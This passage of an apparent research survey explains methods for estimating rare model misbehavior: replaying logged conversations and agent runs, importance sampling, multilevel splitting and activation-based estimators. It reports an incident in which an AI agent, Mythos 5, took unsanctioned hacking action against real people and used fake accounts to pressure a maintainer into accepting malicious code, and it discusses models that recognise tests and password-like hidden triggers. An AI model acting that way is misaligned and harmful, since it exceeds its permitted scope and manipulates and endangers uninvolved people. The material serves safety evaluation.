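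For sexual content, replay predicted a fall but the real rate rose, which Williams and colleagues count as a forecasting failure. But GPT-5.2's replay rate was 37.8 on GPT-5.1's conversations and 100.3 on its own, so the prompts had changed a great deal. GPT-5.2 may still have produced less sexual content than GPT-5.1 in the same situations, as the replay results suggested.

In 12 of the 13 cases with a large change in real use, the replay ratio showed a change in the same direction, but in 10 of those 12 it was closer to 1 than the ratio in real use. Part of this difference is a selection effect, because the largest observed changes are more likely to be ones that chance exaggerated. The rest could come from changed prompts, environment error or both.

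### Replaying agents

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but an investigator can't simply let it use live systems, because it might cause the damage that the replay was meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex with GPT-5.4.

The simulating model had four aids: the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A second model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The second model wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

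GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior in replays matched its real rates roughly within the margin of error. For a risk ratio, this matters more than whether the tool responses look realistic, since realistic responses don't guarantee correct rates. When GPT-5.5 was tested in the same setup before its release, it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The original records are less helpful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which might happen in exactly the cases an investigator cares about.

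### Public conversations for outside investigators

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting their anonymized conversations be released. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

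Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Using WildChat to pick which of two models misbehaved more gave the right answer in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but weak evidence for blaming one of them. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misaligned conduct. Without it, the average error for the misaligned conduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

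Anyone can run models from different companies on public conversations, unlike on a developer's logs. But if two models never misbehave in the same 100,000 conversations, each could still have a misbehavior rate of up to 3 per 100,000. The tests covered only OpenAI's models in ordinary chat, so they don't show how well WildChat would work for other companies' models or for agents.

### Replaying an incident at AISI

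Deployment simulation typically replays many conversations once each. After an incident, an investigator can instead replay a single situation many times to estimate the query-level probability for that situation. AISI did this after an incident in its own tests.

In July 2026, AISI was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. It adds that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts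 to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

These counts already allow a rough comparison. If both reports define unsanctioned action the same way, the other models took such action in 1 of 79 runs. The risk ratio for Mythos 5 is then about 17, with a 95% interval of 2 to 126.

On a long task, an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. For the replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had Mythos 5's work summarized at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary and let a model resume the task for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated all tool responses without internet access.

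The original summary misleadingly described real people as simulated "personas", so the researchers first made its wording neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Because they combined the clarifications at random, the results show the effect of adding more information but not the effect of each clarification.

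Even with all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. In separate questioning, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. If the attack rate is the same with and without the information, the risk ratio for missing information is about 1. So the incident can't be blamed on a lack of information about the maintainer, at least from this point in the task onwards.

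Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section that declared the maintainer out of scope and forbade any attack. If we treat the missing prohibition as the cause, p1 is 1 and p0 is 0.12, which gives a risk ratio of 8.3 (95% interval about 2.9 to 24) and an attributable fraction of 0.88. The researchers note that developers would normally put such a limit in the initial instructions, where its effect could differ.

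Counting worked here because the behavior was very common. In 42% of 2,250 runs across ten models, the model continued the attack, either by preparing for it or carrying it out. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it often treated the setting as simulated.

The high rates depend on where the replay begins. By that point, Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and taken the first steps, so every other model started from an attack in progress. A model that readily continues such an attack might rarely start one. The replay therefore estimates the probability that a model continues from that point, but doesn't measure how often it reaches that point in ordinary use. If one task in a million reached it, the probability per task of reaching it and continuing the attack would be at most about one in a million, even if the model always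 continued.

### The same attack in other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would start such an attack themselves. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the model had to decide what to do next. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party in 60% of 500 runs. The table uses each of the other models as a baseline. For the two models that never tried this, it gives a lower limit based on the rule of three.

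| Baseline model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Risk ratio for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 8.6 |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 60 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 180 |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | at least 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | at least 100 |

The ratio of 180 is based on a single attempt by Mythos 5.1. Each model also ran through the same 100 scenarios two to five times, so the runs aren't fully independent and the lower limits are somewhat too high.

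Several of the baselines also have problems. Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, filled its context window before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs. With more room, it might have attacked more often, which would lower the ratio of 7.5. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking, they mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and the later Anthropic models mostly cited scope or harm. The gap between Mythos 5 and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may therefore partly reflect differences in ability rather than restraint.

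Anthropic's later models had much lower rates, but they also recognized more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better alignment or test recognition explains it. If recognition does, the later models' p0 would be higher in a real task, and ratios such as 60 or 180 would greatly overstate how much safer they are.

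## Searching for the prompts that trigger a rare output

Replay can measure misbehavior that occurs in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer misbehavior, an investigator can search for the prompts that cause it. Developers already do this in red teaming, where people or programs try to make a model misbehave, but red teaming doesn't measure how often users would send the prompts it finds. Importance sampling corrects for the search producing these prompts more often than users would.

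### The importance sampling identity

Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x under the prompt distribution, and f(x) its query-level probability, the chance that the model misbehaves on it. The overall probability of the misbehavior is the average of f over P. The investigator now chooses a second distribution over prompts, Q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

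p = Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over Q, so the investigator can estimate it by drawing N prompts from Q, running the model on each, adding up the importance weights P(x)/Q(x) of the prompts on which it misbehaved, and dividing by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as Q gives some probability to every prompt that can occur under P and cause the misbehavior.

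For example, suppose a model deletes files on only one prompt, which makes up one in a million of all prompts. The proposal picks this prompt half the time and otherwise draws from P. The trigger's weight is 10^-6/0.5 = 2 × 10^-6. In 100 runs, the model deletes files about 50 times, and the estimate is 50 × 2 × 10^-6/100 = 10^-6, the correct value. The relative standard error is 10%. Direct sampling would need 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

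The best possible proposal draws each prompt in proportion to P(x) · f(x). If every prompt either always or never triggers the misbehavior, this proposal draws only triggers, each with a weight of p, so a single run gives p exactly. But building it requires already knowing p and all the triggers, so practical methods approximate it. They differ mainly in how they search for triggers.

### The 2024 benchmark

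Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set up a test for such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. They used three transformers (the standard type of language model) with 1, 2 and 4 layers, all tiny by current standards. The rare event occurred when the model gave its highest next-token probability to one particular target token.

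ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses prompts from eight distributions in which every token is independent of the others. The prompts include strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They had measured these probabilities by running the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) prompts.

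Each method could then use about as much computation as 2^16, or 65,536, runs. With that much computation, direct sampling would find an output with a probability of 10^-5 about half the time, and one with a probability of 10^-9 once in 15,000 attempts. The ground truth is also noisy for the rarest outputs, because an output with a probability of 10^-9 should occur only about four times in 2^32 runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* gives the relative standard error in that case as 48%.

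Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with a·x^c + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss.

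The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number. But choosing the constants requires the true probabilities, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have those in practice. The scores therefore show how accurate a method's estimates are after correction, while an investigator would have to work with the uncorrected ones.

### Two ways to search for prompts

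Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, builds the proposal one position at a time. It uses the model's gradients, which approximate how much the target's logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging these gradients over many prompts gives every possible token x_i at position i a score s_i(x_i). The proposal then favors tokens with high scores:

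q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T)

Here p_i is the original distribution at position i, and T is a temperature. The proposal stays close to p_i when T is high and concentrates on the best-scoring tokens as T falls.

For example, suppose each position has 1,000 equally likely tokens and the target output appears only when three positions hold three particular tokens. Its probability is 0.001³ = 10^-9. If each of the three tokens has a score of 5, all others have a score of 0, and T is 1, the method raises the probability of each from 0.001 to 148/(148 + 999) ≈ 0.13. All three then occur together in about 1 in 460 prompts, so 65,536 runs would produce the target output about 140 times.

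This method fails when tokens matter only in combination. ARC's example is a model that favors the target only if the last two tokens of the prompt are identical. Averaged over all possible neighbors, every token does equally well, so the scores are no help in choosing tokens.

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, scores the whole prompt by the target's logit, M_t(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)

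Sampling from this distribution directly would require computing the logit for every possible prompt, so the method takes a random walk through prompts instead. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and runs the model on the new prompt. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q(x) in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

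Both searches beat the two methods that extrapolate from a model's activations. The token-gradient method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. ARC believes this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and respond more to interactions between tokens. The results also varied a fair amount across the eight distributions.

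Later tests were less favorable to prompt search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the benchmark without the fitted correction, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Both search methods' estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, an activation method came first at every model size, either alone or tied with another activation method.

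In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to speed up the random walk. Every proposed change requires a full run of the model plus a gradient computation, so they added a quick test that discards unpromising changes beforehand. This cut the running time on the 1-layer model by 16.4% with comparable accuracy. On GPT-2, however, both the original and the faster version gave estimates that were far too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that a walk limited to 2^16 model calls rarely reached the prompts that produce the target output.

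### Learning where failures concentrate

Both of Wu and Hilton's methods need gradients, which require access to the model's weights. Kim and colleagues search using only the model's answers. Each of their school math templates has slots for names and numbers and produces about 100,000 equally likely problems. As before, a trial fails if the majority answer is wrong.

A few slot values caused most of the failures. In a problem about colored golf balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. In one of them, the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from ratios with one part water, where the model added an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons.

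Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Start with a proposal that draws all values of each slot equally often.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the proposal, run the model on them and keep the ones it fails.
3. For each slot, calculate each value's share of the failures, counting every failure in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards these shares.
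5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix part of the original distribution back into the proposal, then use the result for importance sampling.

If 2/7 were one of ten possible fractions, it would start with 10% of the draws. The first round would raise its share to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 82% ≈ 17%, and ten rounds would raise it to about 57%. The mixing in step 6, called defensive sampling, protects against failures the search overlooked. If the original distribution makes up 10% of the mixture, the mixture draws every problem at least a tenth as often as the original would, so no weight can exceed 10.

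The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where importance sampling needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling to reach the same precision. That result is an outlier. For the same model and template, the gain was 2.75-fold with a vote among 8 answers instead of 16, and 1.06-fold with a vote among 4. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the largest votes, the median gain was about 4.6-fold. These figures also use the best batch size for each case, which an investigator wouldn't know in advance.

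Voting helps because it removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong, which a prompt search can learn. In ordinary use, however, a single run can do harm. If an agent deletes a user's files, it doesn't matter that it would have behaved well in most other runs. Kim and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective when each trial consists of one answer.

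The method also relies on luck to find its first failures, because a batch without any leaves the proposal unchanged. If a failure has a probability of 1 in a million, ten batches of 100,000 problems, the largest size Kim and colleagues used, have a 37% chance of containing none. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, and most of the error rates they report are far above 1 in a million.

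A successful search can also help explain a failure. Knowing that a model fails mainly on the fraction 2/7 gives an investigator a much better lead than knowing only its error rate. But two models may fail on different values, so anyone estimating a risk ratio should run a separate search for each model. A proposal trained only on the new model's failures could miss the old model's failures and make the estimate of p0 too low.

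### Multilevel splitting

If the only information about each run is whether the model failed, a search has nothing to follow until the first failure turns up. Multilevel splitting uses a graded score and approaches the rare event in steps. Let F_1, F_2, …, F_m be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with F_m as the rare event itself. Then:

P(F_m) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 | F_1) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1))

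A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six steps with a probability of 1/10 each.

Suppose the rare event is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The investigator draws 1,000 prompts and runs the model on each. The length of the 100th-longest answer, say 500 tokens, becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of all prompts reach. The investigator discards the other 900 prompts and replaces them with variations on the remaining 100. Each variation makes small random changes to a prompt, and the investigator keeps it only if the answer still has at least 500 tokens. A Metropolis–Hastings rule ensures that, in the long run, the new prompts follow the original distribution restricted to prompts whose answers reach the threshold.

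The 100 longest answers in this second set give the next threshold, perhaps 900 tokens, which the answers to about 1% of all prompts reach. The investigator continues until at least a tenth of the answers in the current set have 20,000 tokens or more. If this happens in the sixth set and exactly 100 of its 1,000 answers are that long, the estimate is 0.1^5 × 100/1,000 = 10^-6.

The procedure takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the prompts within each set were independent, the relative standard error would be about √(6 × 0.9/100) ≈ 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. In practice, splitting has a larger error because the variations resemble the prompts they came from.

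*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a language model's internal activations. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to partly written answers to a single fixed prompt.

### Splitting on black-box models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) searches over prompts with a system called RARETRAP, which sends prompts to the model and reads its answers without access to weights, gradients or logits.

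Splitting requires small random changes, which are easy to make to numbers but not to text. RARETRAP therefore represents each prompt by 200 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A fixed formula converts these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, where a list of numbers gives each token's position. The prompt consists of the token closest to each point. A slight change to the 200 numbers may replace a few tokens or none. The procedure doesn't ensure that the tokens form a meaningful sentence.

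Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviors that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They counted an answer as extremely repetitive if its score, 1 − D_2 · D_3 · D_4, was at least 0.99, where D_n is the share of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct.

Many of these events weren't rare. In 16 of 40 tests on ten open models, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts triggered the behavior, so Eshra and colleagues just counted how many did. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning produced more than 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

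Estimates for the two frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, required splitting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set of runs reached 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching that length was 3.35 × 10^-4, based on 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have found only about one case. For GPT-5.4 with extra-high effort, the estimated probability was 1.31 × 10^-2. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit, so the user would have seen no text.

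Dividing these two probabilities gives a ratio of 39, but the models ran at different reasoning efforts, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts for Claude. If a blocked prompt never leads to a long answer, Claude's probability on the remaining 27% is about 1.24 × 10^-3, and the ratio falls to about 11. Either ratio could be appropriate, depending on whether the investigator counts the filter as part of the cause.

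Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four configurations. They ran RARETRAP five times in each, and the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons. The lowest probability in their main results is about 2 in 10,000, so RARETRAP's accuracy at 1 in a million is unknown.

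Answer length is also a convenient score for splitting because fairly long answers often turn into endless ones. In one test of the open model OLMo 3 7B, about 1% of prompts led to answers of at least 992 tokens, and 39% of those answers continued to 20,000. File deletions have no such built-in score. An investigator could have a grader rate how far each run went, from mentioning a deletion to preparing the command to executing it. But if the prompts that lead to deletions score no higher than others until the model acts, the first round of selection would discard most of them.

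Coarse ratings can also leave no threshold that separates the top 10% of runs, for example when 60% receive the lowest rating and the other 40% receive the next one. Eshra and colleagues note that such ties can bias their estimates, and their current software doesn't correct for them.

### When the search finds no trigger

All these searches have to find at least one trigger to give a positive estimate. ARC points this out for importance sampling, and splitting ultimately has the same limitation. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so a search would return zero, even though treating the output as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256. A search could fail in a similar way on a model that misbehaves only after a secret password, because a nearly correct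 password might have no effect.

Finding no misbehavior in a search is also much weaker evidence that it is rare than finding none in direct sampling. The rule of three doesn't hold for prompts drawn from a proposal distribution, since the search may have concentrated its runs on harmless prompts. With defensive sampling, the investigator can still get an upper limit on the probability, but only from the share of runs that come from the original distribution. If this share is 10%, then 65,536 runs without misbehavior limit the probability to about 1 in 2,200, compared with 1 in 22,000 for the same number of direct runs. If the investigator estimated the baseline probability as zero because a search found no misbehavior, the risk ratio would be infinite.

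It's harder to notice when a search finds only some of the triggers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage in searches over a model's outputs, but it can also happen in searches over prompts. Suppose the model in the toy example has a second trigger, which also makes up one in a million prompts. The true probability is now 2 × 10^-6. The proposal still picks the first trigger half the time and otherwise draws from P, so it almost never picks the second.

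If 20,000 investigators each made 100 runs, about 19,999 would miss the second trigger and estimate a probability of about 10^-6, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%. The one who drew it would give it a weight of 10^-6/(0.5 × 10^-6) = 2 and estimate a probability of 0.02, which is 10,000 times too high. The average of all 20,000 estimates would be correct, so the method is unbiased, but nearly every investigator would underestimate the probability.

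Statisticians often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, which drops when a few large weights dominate the estimate. This check wouldn't reveal that a search had missed some triggers, because each of the 50 or so deletions in a typical investigation has the same weight. Repeating the search from different starting points is a better check. If the searches find different triggers, each has probably missed some, though agreement doesn't prove that they found them all.

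### Whose prompts?

Even a perfect search gives a probability only for the prompt distribution P. Eshra and colleagues tell readers to treat their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Choosing a different surrogate changes the prompts, and this changed some of their estimates by up to a factor of 100.

The risk ratio still depends on that choice even when both models get the same prompts. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent open models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with the same two surrogates. The last column below shows Qwen's probability divided by Nemotron's.

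| Behavior | Surrogate | Nemotron | Qwen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0013 | 0.072 | 55 |
| At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0067 | 0.086 | 13 |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.87 |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0061 | 0.00088 | 0.14 |

With one surrogate, Qwen and Nemotron are about equally prone to extreme repetition, but with the other, Qwen is only a seventh as prone. Sampling error for probabilities of this size should be in the tens of percent, so the choice of prompts probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

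An investigator would prefer to use real user prompts, but importance weights require P(x), the probability of each prompt, which nobody can calculate for them. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by drawing each token independently, so a prompt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. ARC suggests using text from a second language model as the prompt distribution. That model's logits would give the probability of every prompt, but its text would only approximate what users write.

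A developer with logs can take a simpler approach and define P as a random draw from, say, 100 million recorded conversations. Each conversation then has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the developer can calculate the weights for any proposal that favors the riskier ones. Suppose the model has permission to change files in only 1% of these conversations. The proposal can skip the rest without missing a trigger, because the model can't delete files in them. In the remaining conversations, the new model deletes files 2,000 times per million runs instead of 20, the old model does so 100 times instead of once, and each conversation has a weight of 0.01. Estimating the risk ratio to within a factor of two would then take about 84,000 runs per model instead of 8.4 million.

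## Estimating from the model's internal activations

Some misbehaviors may have triggers that no search over prompts will find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers at ARC therefore want to estimate how likely a misbehavior is without seeing it happen.

ARC's SHA-256 example shows that it can be possible to estimate a behavior's probability without finding a prompt that triggers it. In a variant of the example, a model deletes files whenever the hash of its prompt begins with 40 zero bits. Finding such a prompt takes about a trillion attempts, and near misses give no guidance, because changing one character of the prompt scrambles the whole hash. But anyone who knows how the model works can put the probability at 2^-40, about 1 in a trillion.

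That figure assumes the hash behaves like a random number. Suppose the model instead deletes files when the hash matches the hash of a secret password. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of 1 in 2^256, but the true probability equals how often users type the password.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 Alignment Research Center post by Mark Xu, applies similar reasoning to a network's internal activations. Suppose a grader flags an action only if 20 internal quantities are all unusually large, and each is large on 1% of prompts. If the quantities are independent, the probability of a flagged action is 0.01^20 = 10^-40, which is far too small to confirm by searching for flagged actions or counting them.

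Assuming that events are independent when their relationship is unknown can produce very inaccurate estimates. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) applies this assumption to counting valid Sudoku grids, in which each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes must contain all nine digits. Multiplying the number of possible grids by the probabilities that a random grid meets each requirement gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, but there are about 7 × 10^21. The requirements overlap, so a grid that meets some of them is much more likely to meet the rest.

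Wu and Hilton's 2024 benchmark included two estimators of this kind, which they call activation extrapolation. Both run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to its activations or logits, and use the tail of that distribution to estimate the rare event's probability. As in their prompt searches, the rare event is a particular target token getting the highest logit.

### The Gaussian baseline

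Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler estimator. For each prompt, it records how far the target token's logit falls short of the highest logit. It treats this shortfall as normally distributed and calculates the probability that it reaches zero.

For example, if the shortfall averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations below the mean, and the normal distribution gives a probability of 2.9 × 10^-7. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation has heavier tails and gives 6.6 × 10^-4, about 2,300 times as high. The method uses only the mean and standard deviation, so it gives the same estimate in both cases.

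Wu and Hilton intended this as a baseline. They added constants to the formula and fitted them to tokens with known probabilities, but its estimates were still barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The more elaborate estimator, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's activations just before it converts them into logits. In the small models of the benchmark, these are 512 numbers per prompt. The method works as follows:

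1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activations.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token. Its direction is the shortest route from a typical activation to the target.
4. Split each activation into a, its component along this direction, and b, everything else.
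5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic activations.
6. Calculate the share of synthetic activations that produce the target token.

With n = 2^16 = 65,536 prompts, there are 2^32 combinations, the same as the number of runs used to compute the benchmark's true probabilities. The smallest positive estimate is 1/2^32, or about 2 × 10^-10, compared with about 1.5 × 10^-5 for direct sampling with 65,536 runs.

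For any given b, the values of a that produce the target token form a single interval, so the computer can sort the n values of a and look up how many fall inside instead of checking every combination. The same activations can be reused for every target token, while a prompt search has to start again for each one.

The method improves most on direct sampling when a and b contribute about equally to the output. Wu and Hilton derive formulas for an idealized case in which both are normally distributed. By these formulas, detecting an event with a probability of 1 in a million takes roughly 1,000 samples if a and b matter equally, and 2,200 if b matters twice as much as a. If only a matters, it takes a million, the same as direct sampling.

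### Uncorrelated but dependent

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but combining them freely is valid only if they are independent. For example, suppose a and b are single numbers and the model outputs the target token only when both are +10.

In one version, a is +10 or −10 with equal probability on 1 prompt in 1,000, and b is 0 on those prompts. On another 1 in 1,000, a is 0 and b is +10 or −10, again with equal probability. Both are 0 on all other prompts. The correlation between a and b is zero, and the model never outputs the target token. But QLD pairs an a of +10 from one prompt with a b of +10 from another, so it estimates the token's probability as (1/2,000)², or 1 in 4 million.

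In another version, a and b are both large on 1 prompt in 1,000, each with its own random sign, and both are 0 on the rest. Their correlation is again zero, but both are +10 on 1 prompt in 4,000. Each component on its own has the same distribution as before, so QLD still gives 1 in 4 million, which is now 1,000 times too low.

More samples don't fix this kind of error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more than 65,536 samples, it improved but then leveled off, still performing worse than the prompt searches. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its performance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that QLD's errors on real models are mostly overestimates and are largest for the rarest tokens. It suggests that the cause is a few activations with extreme values, which can still affect the estimate after whitening.

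Both activation methods did worse than the prompt searches in 2024. The table compares the methods' mean Itakura–Saito losses (lower is better) after Wu and Hilton's fitted correction.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
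| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD performed best in only 1 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt type, and its average loss grew with model size. These results somewhat understate its accuracy, because the code had a bug in the step that finds the shortest vector. The fitted correction also helped the searches, whose estimates were often zero.

### Splitting in activation space

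Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, who found the bug, propose applying multilevel splitting to the activations without recombining them. Activations are easier than text to change in small random steps. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the rare event occurs when the score reaches zero.

The method starts by whitening 65,536 activations from ordinary prompts and modeling each of the 512 coordinates with a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It then takes a population of 2,000 activations and sets a score threshold that the top 40% reach. It replaces the rest with copies of those that reach the threshold, then moves every activation in 900 small steps. Each step combines a random move with a pull towards more typical activations. The method rejects any step that takes the score below the threshold, and uses a Metropolis–Hastings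 rule to keep the population consistent with the fitted distribution.

Repeating this raises the threshold until it reaches zero. For an event with a probability of 1 in a million, that takes about 15 rounds, since 0.4^15 is about 10^-6. Each step runs only the last part of the model, but the method uses about 27 million steps. It takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token, and three to seven times as long as the prompt searches.

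The accuracy of the resulting probability depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens with prompts made of hexadecimal characters. With five degrees of freedom, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share rose to 92% with a normal distribution, which has much thinner tails, and fell to zero with three degrees of freedom, which gives heavier tails. The choice of distribution made little difference for the two other types of prompt they tried.

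The fitted distribution also treats the 512 coordinates as independent, the same assumption that causes problems for QLD. When Parulekar and Liu used a distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together, the remaining severe underestimates on hexadecimal prompts disappeared. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible prompt, which is also a problem with QLD's synthetic activations.

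### A loss that stays finite at zero

To avoid the need for a fitted correction, Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q with the following loss:

loss = q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, integrated from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α determines how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same whether an estimate is too high or too low by a given factor. At α = 2, the loss is larger for underestimates, and setting ε to zero gives the Itakura–Saito loss exactly. For any α, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability.

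The table below applies the formula to a true probability of 1 in a million, using the values of ε from their main comparison.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | 1,065 | 3.0 million |

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods in general, and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

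### How the ranking reverses

Which activation method is better depends on α. The table shows their average losses over all eight types of prompt.

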